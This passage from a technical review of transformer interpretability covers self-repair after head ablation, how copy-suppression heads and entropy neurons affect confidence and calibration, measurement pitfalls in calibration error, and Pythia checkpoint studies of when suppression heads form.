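Here $D$ is the direct contribution removed, and $H$ is the resulting fall in the logit difference. The other three terms make up the repair. $R$ is released suppression, or how much less the copy-suppression heads suppress the name. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the normalisation.

In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, the copy-suppression heads normally lowered the logit difference by 0.41. Zeroing the ten strongest retrieval heads shrank this reduction by 0.32. The total repair was 0.97, so weaker suppression accounted for about a third of it, not far from the 39% in GPT-2 Small. Other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51, and the normalisation accounted for the remaining 0.14.

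Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The same number of heads contributes different amounts in different models, so they compared them at the point where the removed direct contribution was 0.5 logits:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by released suppression | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
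| Restored by everything else | about 0.18 | about 0.07 |
| Remaining fall in logit difference | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The smallest model more than made up for the damage, while the largest made up for only about a quarter of it. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.2, compared with 1.1 in the smallest model. McDougall and colleagues also found weak suppression in Llama-2.

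Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and then correct the overshoot. Measured with the logit lens, the average logit difference in the four smaller models rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models, it was highest at the output. Suppression and overshoot broadly grew together across saved training checkpoints, but this is a correlation, and the size of the overshoot depends on how the logit lens handles normalisation.

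The comparison may understate suppression in the larger models because Gupta and colleagues counted two copy-suppression heads at every size. If a 12-billion-parameter model spreads suppression over more than two heads, the rest would be counted under "everything else".

Later heads may also still be responding when their net response is small. In Pythia-12B, the changes in other heads' direct effects added up to only 0.07 logits after a somewhat larger ablation. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of those heads from changing, the logit difference fell by a further 0.30. Some heads may therefore have been compensating while others made the damage worse.

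These experiments removed heads that support the correct answer and deliberately left copy-suppression heads intact, so they don't show how much a large model compensates for losing a negative head. The clearest evidence of this compensation is still L11H10's response to L10H7 in GPT-2 Small.

### Why self-repair happens

Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn backup heads because of dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, although it could still strengthen self-repair. They conjecture instead, without testing it, that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favor models that can work without that component.

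Rushing and Nanda discuss iterative inference, the idea that the residual stream holds a draft of the final prediction and each layer tends to improve it. If a name mover fails to copy " John", the draft still lacks the name, and a later head that can copy names will do so, without any component having to detect that another is missing.

Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence supports this idea. Backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, so they do more than compensate for ablated heads. When the researchers gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names. They also found heads that reduce their output when it is already present in the stream they read. After the researchers added three times the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium to the stream it reads, the head's direct effect shrank.

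Other components fit the idea poorly. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models don't seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads or previous-token heads. Circuits that need several heads to act in sequence, such as the one containing the S-inhibition heads, are also hard to describe as repeated improvements to one prediction.

Self-repair may simply be a side effect of putting the model in a state that did not occur in training. Rescaling by the normalisation is one such side effect, though Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that it accounts for only around 30% of self-repair. They warn that other cases of self-repair may turn out to be similar.

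Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They tested this by changing a component's output gradually instead of deleting it. Take two prompts with opposite answers, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the component's activations on them, with midpoint $m$. The activation is set to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}(a' - a).$$

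At $\lambda = 1$ the component is unchanged, at 0 it doesn't distinguish between the two answers, and at −1 it has its value from the other prompt. If self-repair were an emergency response, a later component should stay the same until the damage reached some threshold. If the component always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength, its contribution should follow a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{constant} + \gamma\lambda.$$

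A negative slope $\gamma$ means that the component supports the answer more as the earlier signal weakens.

The formula also shows why different ablations can give different amounts of self-repair. Suppose an activation is 3 on one prompt and −1 on the other. Replacing it with the mean, 1, gives $\lambda = 0$, but replacing it with zero gives $\lambda = -0.5$. If the later component responded linearly, its response would be 50% larger with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

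On the names task in GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on 300 pairs of sentences with the names swapped. The contributions of seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers changed linearly with that output, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by backup head 11.2 at −0.127. Making the name movers' output neutral therefore raises L10H7's contribution by about 0.89 logits, and reversing that output raises it by about 1.77.

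L11H10's response was curved, with a slope indistinguishable from zero. This may be because L11H10 depends on L10H7. When the name movers are weaker, L11H10 has less to suppress, but L10H7 also suppresses less, which leaves more for L11H10.

"Release of opposition" describes L10H7 well but is less convincing for the other heads. Head 10.0 is a name mover, yet its slope is also negative (−0.055). A negative slope shows that a head's contribution increases gradually as the signal weakens, not that the head opposed the answer to begin with.

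Ahmad and colleagues found similar patterns in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. They tested 81 neurons and other small units, of which 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of the slopes were negative. They had picked units linked to words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions don't describe the models as a whole. A curve predicted intermediate values better than a straight line, so the linear rule is an approximation. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict the 30% estimate, because removing an activation often shrinks the residual stream, while swapping in a real one may not.

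Components often oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern but does show self-repair, so layer-by-layer correction can't fully explain self-repair.

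Two other studies add little to this question. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of name mover 9.9 increased during fine-tuning on the names task, which suggests that training can strengthen self-repair. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models recover from missing or misspelled words in a prompt, which they treat as a separate problem from recovering from ablated components.

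The evidence suggests that compensation has several causes. Negative heads and erasure neurons compensate because the ablation removes a signal they normally respond to. Iterative inference is a plausible explanation for backup heads, but nobody has found the signal those heads respond to. Some of the remaining compensation is an artefact of the ablation.

### Checking an ablation for compensation

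Four checks help separate a negative head's own effect from the response of the rest of the model:

1. **Compare the direct effect with the full ablation.** Compute both on the same tokens and subtract, keeping the signs. A gap shows that later components matter, but not necessarily that they are compensating, because a head may also supply information that they normally use.

2. **Remove heads jointly.** For heads A and B, compare the joint change with the sum of the separate changes. In the isolated names circuit, the difference for L10H7 and L11H10 is 0.97 − 0.17 − 0.03 = 0.77. To find candidates for B, remove A and see which heads become more important, as Gong and colleagues did for backup heads. Random pairs from the same layers provide a baseline, since removing more heads usually does more damage.

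3. **Freeze later components.** Store their outputs from the intact model, remove the head, and put the stored outputs of the suspected responders back. Do the same with heads that barely respond, as a control. The frozen run isn't automatically the true effect. In Pythia-2.8B, Gupta and colleagues removed a direct contribution of 0.89 logits. The logit difference fell by 0.48 when all components could respond and by 1.77 when the selected backup and copy-suppression heads were frozen, twice the amount removed. For calibration, the main result should come from the unfrozen run, as with the normalisation.

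4. **Report the spread across tokens.** Give the median and range of self-repair in logits. Percentages become extreme when a head's direct effect is close to zero. Splitting the tokens by the intact model's confidence would show whether compensation is weaker where the model is already overconfident.

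## Measuring confidence and calibration with the head removed

Lowering the logit of a likely token usually makes a model less confident, but it can also make it more confident. Suppose only three words could follow "All's fair in love and", and without the negative head their logits are 4 for " love", 3 for " war" and 1 for " peace". In case A of the table, the head lowers " love" by 1.5. In case B, " love" starts at 3.2 instead of 4, and the head lowers it by 3. Entropy and loss are in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

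| Case | Logit of " love" | P(" love") | P(" war") | Entropy | Loss if " war" is right | Loss if " love" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without head | 4.0 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| A, with head | 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| B, without head | 3.2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| B, with head | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 2.98 |

In case A the head lowers the loss by about 0.8 nats when " love" is wrong and raises it by about 0.7 when " love" is right. These effects cancel out on average if " love" is right 53% of the time. Without the head the model gives " love" a probability of 71%, and if that were accurate, the head would raise the average loss. A fixed reduction of this size lowers the average loss only if the earlier layers give the copied token much too high a probability. A head that could distinguish wrong copies from right ones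 would lower the loss even if the earlier layers were well calibrated.

In case B the head removes the main competitor of " war". Entropy falls from 0.87 to 0.55, so the model is more confident with the head than without it. The derivative of the entropy with respect to one token's logit shows when this happens:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial \ell_k} = p_k\,(-\ln p_k - H).$$

For a leading token, $-\ln p_k$ is smaller than $H$ and the derivative is negative, so lowering the logit a little raises the entropy. Once the token is unlikely enough, lowering its logit further reduces the entropy. With these three words, the entropy peaks at 0.89, when " love" has a probability of 41%. A head that suppresses a token can therefore make the model either less or more confident.

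### Entropy and overconfidence in GPT-2 Small

McDougall and colleagues measured this for the heads of GPT-2 Small by computing the entropy of the final logits before and after subtracting a single head's output from them. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of components that help narrow down the next token. L10H7 raises it and stands out more than any other head. The effects of L11H10 and L8H10, the other two negative heads, are smaller but noticeable. On average, L10H7 therefore acts as in case A. The paper shows the results as a colour map without exact values, so the size of the effect is unclear.

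The calibration measure starts from the calibration curve, which plots how often a prediction is right, $a(p)$, against the probability $p$ that the model gave it. A perfectly calibrated model has $a(p) = p$. An overconfident model has a flatter curve, because its 90% predictions come true less than 90% of the time and its 10% predictions come true more than 10% of the time.

Their overconfidence metric compares the model's deviation from perfect calibration with that of a perfectly overconfident model, one that only ever makes predictions with absolute certainty. They describe the metric in words and a sketch. One natural reading is

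$$O = \frac{\int_0^1 \bigl(a(p) - p\bigr)\,c(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 c(p)^2\,dp},$$

where $c(p)$ is the deviation of the perfectly overconfident model. $O$ is 1 for that model, 0 for a calibrated one and negative for an underconfident one.

For example, suppose the perfectly overconfident curve is flat at 50%, so that $c(p) = 0.5 - p$, and the model's calibration curve is a straight line. A model whose 90% predictions come true 80% of the time and whose 10% predictions come true 20% of the time then scores 0.25. If its 90% predictions came true 95% of the time and its 10% predictions 5% of the time, it would score −0.125.

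Unlike ECE, the metric keeps the direction of the error, but a score of zero doesn't guarantee good calibration. If accuracy is 5 points above the predicted probability at both 0.3 and 0.7, the two errors cancel. The integral also gives every probability level the same weight, whereas ECE weights each bin by its number of predictions, so a range with few predictions could strongly affect the score.

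### A contradiction about the direction

McDougall and colleagues removed each head's direct effect, measured the change in $O$, and reversed its sign to get the head's own effect on overconfidence. Their two results for L10H7 contradict each other. According to the figure's caption, the head decreases overconfidence, but according to the text, removing its direct effect "is enough to push the model from net over-confident to net under-confident".

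$O$ is the intact model's score, and $O'$ is the score without the head's direct effect. That direct effect is $O - O'$.

| Claim | What it implies | Head's effect, $O - O'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Caption: the head decreases overconfidence | $O' > O$ | Negative |
| Text: removal turns an overconfident model underconfident | $O > 0 > O'$ | Positive |

Removing the head should make an overconfident model more overconfident if the caption is right, but if the text is right, the head caused the overconfidence.

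The caption is probably right, because it agrees with the entropy result and with the suggestion in the same appendix that negative heads may reduce overconfidence. The simplest explanation is that the text swaps "over-confident" and "under-confident". If so, intact GPT-2 Small is slightly underconfident on this metric and becomes overconfident without L10H7. But this is a guess, and the entropy result can't confirm it, because calibration also depends on how often the predictions are right.

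The swapped reading would not show that the head improves calibration either. Calibration improves if the head moves the score from 0.05 to −0.02, but worsens if the head moves it from 0.02 to −0.05. The paper's abstract nonetheless states that L10H7 "improves overall model calibration". The lower loss with the head in place doesn't establish this, because loss also depends on how well the model identifies the right token.

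Both the 2023 preprint and the version published in November 2024 contain the contradiction. There seems to be no published correction, and no replication that reports the sign. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), one of the newest studies of suppressing heads, instead measures how strongly a model prefers the correct name over the repeated one. In each model, it selects the head whose replacement by an average most weakens that preference (L8H9 at 160 million parameters, L12H12 at 410 million and L11H0 at 1 billion). These heads help the model by lowering a wrong answer's score, which can make the model more confident, as case B shows. The preference between two names doesn't measure changes in the rest of the distribution.

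### Neurons that act like a temperature setting

Some neurons change confidence without singling out any token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer whose output vectors are unusually long but hardly affect any logit directly. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons.

To find these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's output vector aligns with each token's row of the unembedding, and took the variance across tokens. A variance near zero means the neuron adds about the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities nearly unchanged. Training normally penalises large weights, so it is unclear why a neuron with no apparent effect would keep a long output vector.

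GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding gives almost no weight to about a dozen of them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. Their output makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together.

Suppose the stream has length 4 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 3. The new length is 5, so every logit shrinks to four fifths of its value, which is a temperature of 1.25. Applied to the three words of case A, this gives:

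| | P(" love") | P(" war") | Entropy | Loss if " war" is right | Loss if " love" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 1.35 | 0.35 |
| Entropy neuron | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 0.43 |
| Negative head | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

Both components raise the entropy, but the neuron leaves " love" on top. Its effect on the loss is much smaller in either direction.

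Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting a neuron's activation to its average, once with the normalisation's divisor free to change and once with it frozen. They tested six entropy neurons and 100 random ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the divisor made a large difference to the effect on the loss for the entropy neurons, but no significant difference for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect, measured with the divisor frozen, was only a small fraction of the total. They found entropy neurons in several model families, including Llama-2 7B.

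One of the strongest, neuron 11.2378 in GPT-2 Small, behaves much as Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads might. It slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very high losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging, again in the sense of a flatter distribution. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduces the resulting loss.

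Neuron 11.2378 is also active in repeated text, where L10H7 and L11H10 suppress predictions. The test used 100 sequences, each with 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. During the repeat, holding the neuron down to its average from the first half reduced entropy by up to 70%. Entropy was already low there, so the drop in nats may be modest. The same treatment of two other entropy neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly increased entropy, so entropy neurons don't always raise it.

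Induction heads, which continue repeated text, drive neuron 11.2378. When Stolfo and colleagues forced induction head L5H1 to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell sharply. Doing the same to L5H5 and L6H9 as well brought the activation close to its level in unrepeated text. The neuron comes after L10H7, so fully ablating L10H7 might change the neuron's activity too, and that change would count towards the head's effect on confidence.

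Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. These neurons move the model's prediction towards or away from a guess based only on how common each token is. Neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M moves it towards that guess and lowers confidence. Surprisingly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones, which suggests that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. Like a negative head, the neuron lowers particular logits, but which logits it lowers doesn't depend on which tokens appear in the text.

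### Later tests of entropy neurons

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced GPT-2's normalisations one at a time with division by a constant, fine-tuning the model after each step. If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working once it is fixed. Replacing the activations of any of the top three entropy neurons with an average changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

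That version was also more confident than the original model. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86, and its ECE was 0.034, up from about 0.019. (The paper's printed starting value, 0.0019, lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) These differences include any effect of fine-tuning, which by itself also weakened the neurons somewhat. Baroni and colleagues think the rise in overconfidence is too large for the neurons to be the only cause.

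Entropy neurons may also restrain copying. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models a false statement followed by its own beginning, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then set the entropy neurons in the last layer to their average activations and recorded whether the answer changed. In Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, they did this to 12 neurons and compared the result with 100 random sets of the same size:

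| Answer before the ablation | Switched to the false statement | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The fact the model had learned | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither the fact nor the false statement | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The neurons therefore hold back copying a little, but mostly where the model was giving a third answer. The model rarely switched away from a fact it had learned. Compared with the random sets, the overall share of changed answers was in the top 1% for Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2. It was around the 91st percentile for Mistral-7B and the 92nd for Pythia-1.4B, so the evidence for those two models is weak.

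The models always chose the most likely token, and a change in temperature doesn't alter the ranking of tokens, so it can't explain these switches. The neurons must also have small direct effects on particular logits, so even the components closest to a pure confidence control change some answers.

### Calibration across layers

Work on larger models suggests that confidence changes over several late layers. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) applied the logit lens after every layer of Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, mainly on MMLU questions. In Phi-2, accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off by about layer 26. Expected calibration error kept rising until about layer 28, then fell towards the output while accuracy hardly changed. The other models showed similar patterns.

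Joshi and colleagues call this late stage a confidence correction phase. Negative heads could be one cause, since they sit late in the network and act on predictions that earlier layers have already made. However, the experiment measures whole layers, so it can't separate the effects of heads from those of neurons. It also relies on the logit lens, which is approximate.

They next tested whether the directions that entropy neurons use are responsible. Deleting the directions with the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's singular values, which include those that entropy neurons use, changed the calibration scores only slightly, raising some and lowering others. This does not rule out the finding that entropy neurons affect confidence, because the test changes how the model reads the residual stream, not how the neurons increase its norm.

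Joshi and colleagues then took the changes that Phi-2's last three layers make to the residual stream, scaled them to the same length, averaged them, and added a small multiple of the average direction back into the stream. This lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from MMLU's humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but it did not transfer to Mistral or Llama-2.

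*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* used the tuned lens to track the probability of the final answer through the layers of five models on 12 datasets, and found largely similar paths for certain and uncertain answers. Late layers may therefore adjust confidence in much the same way whether or not the answer is uncertain.

*DiCal* (2026) attributes the overconfidence of post-trained models, such as chat models, to changes from their pretrained versions in both the final distribution and the processing inside the layers. To correct it, the method fits a single temperature by comparing the two versions, without labelled answers. After such training, a negative head found in a base model may act on predictions that are inflated in a different way.

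### Measurement choices that can reverse the result

Removing a head can seem to improve calibration or have no effect on it, depending on whether confidence is measured over all tokens or only the answer options. In a multiple-choice prompt, the letters A to D all appear in the text, so a copy-suppressing head could lower the logits of all four. Suppose that with the head in place, the four letters share 60% of the full distribution, the top letter has 42%, and the top letter is right 60% of the time. Measured over all tokens, the model is underconfident by 18 points. Measured over the four letters, its confidence is 70%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. If removing the head raises all four logits by 0.5, the underconfidence shrinks to 10 points and the overconfidence doesn't change.

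Papers don't always make clear whether they measure confidence over the whole vocabulary or only over the answer options. Joshi and colleagues define it over the whole vocabulary, but they report an accuracy near 25% in early layers. This suggests that they compared only the four options, because an early layer would rarely rank an answer letter above every other token.

ECE on the top answer also ignores the probabilities of the other answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) separates this confidence calibration from class-wise calibration, which checks the probability of every option. A head that mainly lowers the probability of the second choice could affect the two measures differently. With $k$ options, the top answer's probability can't fall below $1/k$, so with four options the bins below 0.25 are always empty.

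**Number of bins**

Suppose a model is 60% confident in half its answers and gets 70% of them right. It is 90% confident in the other half and gets 80% right. Removing a head raises the confidences to 68% and 92% without changing any answers.

| | ECE with one bin | ECE with two bins |
|---|---|---|
| With the head | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Without the head | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Removing the head appears to hurt calibration when it is measured with one wide bin, where underconfident and overconfident answers cancel, but appears to help when it is measured with two. Because the direction of the effect depends on the bins, the result is weak evidence about the head.

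**The sample size.** Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero, because accuracy in a finite bin varies by chance. For a bin of $n$ independent predictions with true accuracy $a$, the expected gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}.$$

Even a perfectly calibrated model shows some gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, because the bin holds a finite number of predictions. With 100 predictions and an accuracy of 70%, the average gap is 0.037, more than twice the change in expected calibration error (ECE) that Baroni and colleagues found after removing normalisation from GPT-2 Medium. With 10,000 predictions it is 0.004. The gap also shrinks near certainty, to 0.017 for 100 predictions at 95%, so removing a head can change the measured ECE just by moving predictions between bins.

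Using the same questions with and without the head removes part of this noise. To estimate the rest, researchers can resample the questions with replacement many times and recompute the difference in ECE each time. For running text, they should sample whole documents because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

**Changes in accuracy.** Removing the head in case A changes the top word as well as its probability. Over many predictions, confidence might rise from 70% to 75% while accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. The gap between them falls from 10 points to 7, even though the model is more confident. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports accuracy alongside two kinds of ECE to check that better calibration doesn't come with a loss of ability.

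Another check is to score the intact model's top answer both with and without the head. Accuracy is then the same in both runs, so any change in the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the probability of that answer. It also helps to average the results separately for right and wrong answers, because corrections that apply everywhere can also reduce justified confidence in correct answers (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*).

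The published entropy and calibration results for L10H7 cover only its direct effect. L11H10 and the later MLPs would respond to a full ablation, so confidence would probably change less, and on some text it could change in the opposite direction.

The result of even a direct removal depends on whether the normalisation's divisor is frozen or recomputed. Baroni and colleagues compared the two versions for every head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens and the logit of the correct token. On average, the difference was 49% of the size of the effect. McDougall and colleagues don't specify which version they used to calculate entropy.

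Worse calibration after an ablation doesn't show that the head's function was to regulate confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that training on next-token loss should remove any miscalibration that a simple adjustment of the outputs could fix. A base model should then be well calibrated on familiar kinds of questions, provided it can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. If so, removing almost any important head could make calibration worse. It is therefore useful to compare the head with others in the same layers whose removal changes the loss by a similar amount.

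The theory makes no such prediction for models trained by reinforcement learning, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that instruction tuning systematically broke the calibration of base models. An overconfident instruction-tuned model could therefore become better calibrated after losing any head that supports its leading answer, even if that head has nothing to do with judging uncertainty.

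## Testing why suppression heads form during training

The entropy and calibration results for L10H7 come from a fully trained model, so they don't show that the head formed because the model was overconfident. McDougall and colleagues warn that a head's main use after training may differ from the reason it formed. For example, L10H7's suppression of word variants, such as " prison" after " prisons", could have developed later. Finding out why the head formed requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

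### Three explanations

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations, all of which they call speculative.

According to the overconfidence explanation, negative heads form because very high confidence brings little benefit and a large risk. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.99. Raising that token's logit by 1 increases its probability to 0.996. This lowers the loss by 0.006 if the token is right and raises it by 0.99 if it is wrong, so it lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than 99.4% of the time.

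Under the copying explanation, suppression heads form to correct other heads. Most words are more likely to appear in a text that has already used them, so a model early in training can lower its loss by copying words from the text. Copying also produces mistakes such as "All's fair in love and love", which a suppression head can correct.

The shared-embedding explanation applies to models such as GPT-2, which use one matrix for embedding and unembedding. If $u_i$ is token $i$'s row of that matrix, the token's own embedding adds

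$$u_i \cdot u_i = \|u_i\|^2$$

to its logit as the next token, ignoring normalisation. This number is always positive, which biases the model towards repeating the current token, and a negative head could cancel the bias.

The explanations predict different things during training:

| Explanation | What checkpoints should show | Without shared embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | As the head forms, it helps most where the model gives a wrong token a very high probability | The head still forms |
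| Copying | The head forms as other heads start to copy | The head still forms |
| Shared embeddings | Early in training, the head attends from each token to itself | No such head |

It is hard to choose between the three explanations by studying only fully trained models. For example, all three can account for why L10H7 suppresses function words such as " of" least. Function words tend to have short unembedding vectors, which weaken the bias towards repeating them and may make predictions of them less confident. Seeing " of" once also gives little reason to expect it again, so there is less copying to correct.

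McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so sharing one matrix can't be the only cause. Sharing may still strengthen the heads, since the strongest negative heads they found were in GPT-2 Small and in GPT-2 models trained at Stanford, all of which share the matrix.

### Rough timing from Pythia checkpoints

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, about step 1,000 of 143,000. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports the same timing. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000. Copy-suppression heads appeared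 on the same timescale, but at different speeds and with different strengths.

This fits the copying explanation but is too coarse to show which came first. Tigges and colleagues scored only heads in the circuits they had found for each task, and they note that circuits from early checkpoints, when the model does the task badly, generally mean little. They identified copy suppression using the preserving ablation that McDougall and colleagues designed for L10H7, but many ordinary heads in GPT-2 Small also score highly on it.

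### A period of preferring the wrong name

Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin examined the order more closely in *Copying Before Suppression*. They used the names task, in which the model should finish a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. At each checkpoint they counted how often the correct name had a higher logit than the other name, so guessing would score 50%.

Pythia-160M started near 50%, fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100%. Pythia-410M fell to 29.3% at step 2,000, and Pythia-1B fell to 36.3% at step 1,000. At these low points, the models preferred the repeated name.

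Pythia-160M's general performance improved throughout, so the loss alone did not reveal the problem. On a fixed sample of text from The Pile, its loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000, 2.96 at step 3,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

The dip also occurred in nine other training runs of Pythia-160M, which differed in the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. Their average low point was 27.7%. With new names and sentences, Pythia-160M still fell to 34.2%.

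At its low point, Pythia-160M favored the repeated name over the correct one, but gave them average probabilities of only 2.4% and 1.2%. On nearly 99% of prompts, its top prediction was neither name.

### Replacing the heads that copy the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin first looked for heads that caused the wrong preference:

1. At the low point, replace each head's output in turn on a set of selection prompts. Keep the head if this raises both the correct name's probability and its lead over the stronger of two rivals, the repeated name and a name that isn't in the prompt.
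2. Rank these heads on separate prompts, then fix the set.
3. Average each chosen head's output at the last position over control prompts in which no name repeats.
4. On new prompts with a repeated name, replace the outputs of all the chosen heads with these averages and measure the change in the logit difference.

The control prompts and the final test prompts shared no names or sentence templates. Averaging over many names avoided inserting a particular name, which could weaken the repeated name by competing with it.

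| Model at its low point | Heads replaced | Change in logit difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | 0.529 to 1.132 |
| Pythia-410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | 0.179 to 0.388 |
| Pythia-1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | 0.165 to 0.640 |
| Separately trained 160M | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | 0.004 to 0.362 |

The last model has the same design as Pythia-160M, but its checkpoints around the dip are only 50 steps apart. In all four models, the chosen heads had been pushing the prediction towards the wrong name. The correct name's lead over both rivals, a stricter measure, also rose in every model, but its interval included zero for Pythia-1B and the separately trained model.

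Dahiya and Blondin separately tested whether the heads copy, which these results don't show. At the first mention of the repeated name, they replaced only the heads' value vectors (the information a head takes from a position) with those from a prompt that had a different name there. In Pythia-160M, the original name's logit fell by 2.0 and the substituted name's rose by 2.3. The heads' output changed with the name at the position they read from, as copying requires.

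In all four models, mentioning a name twice raised its logit by less than the sum of the effects of one mention in each place. An extra boost for appearing twice should have raised it by more than that sum, so plain copying is the better explanation.

Dahiya and Blondin also compared the chosen heads with 200 sets of heads from the same layers, matched on properties such as attention to the names and output size. In Pythia-160M, replacing the chosen heads changed the logit difference by 1.09, while no matched set changed it by more than 0.06. In the separately trained model, the chosen heads changed it by 0.319 and the best matched set by 0.316, and on the stricter measure at least one matched set did better. The evidence that the chosen heads are special is therefore weak in that model, the only one with closely spaced checkpoints.

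### Tracing the suppressing head back

For suppression, Dahiya and Blondin chose a head in the finished Pythia-160M and traced it back through earlier checkpoints. They chose L8H9 because replacing it most weakened the model's preference for the correct name. The table shows the head's attention from the last position to the second mention of the repeated name, and how far its output points along that name's unembedding direction. A negative value for the second measure means the head lowers the name's logit.

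| Step | Attention to the second mention | Output along the name's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (low point) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.220 |

L8H9 did almost nothing at the low point and became active within the next 1,000 steps, as the model began to recover. In the fully trained model, replacing it lowers the logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, though the model still gives the correct name the higher logit on 78% of prompts.

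To test whether learning in this one head could produce the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final weights into the model at the low point and left everything else unchanged. They did the same with L12H12 in Pythia-410M and L11H0 in Pythia-1B. The share of the total improvement that this recovers is

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{transplant}} - \text{LD}_{\text{low}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{end}} - \text{LD}_{\text{low}}},$$

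where LD is the average logit difference.

| Model | Low point | With the final head | End of training | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 3.790 | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 3.093 | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 3.226 | 40.5% |

Transplanting one head's weights was enough to make each model prefer the correct name on average. As a control, transplanting eight random heads at once recovered −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9%. Multiplying the early L8H9's output by 16 didn't help much either, as Pythia-160M still chose the correct name only 36% of the time. The early head therefore still had to learn where to attend and what to write, rather than just produce a stronger output.

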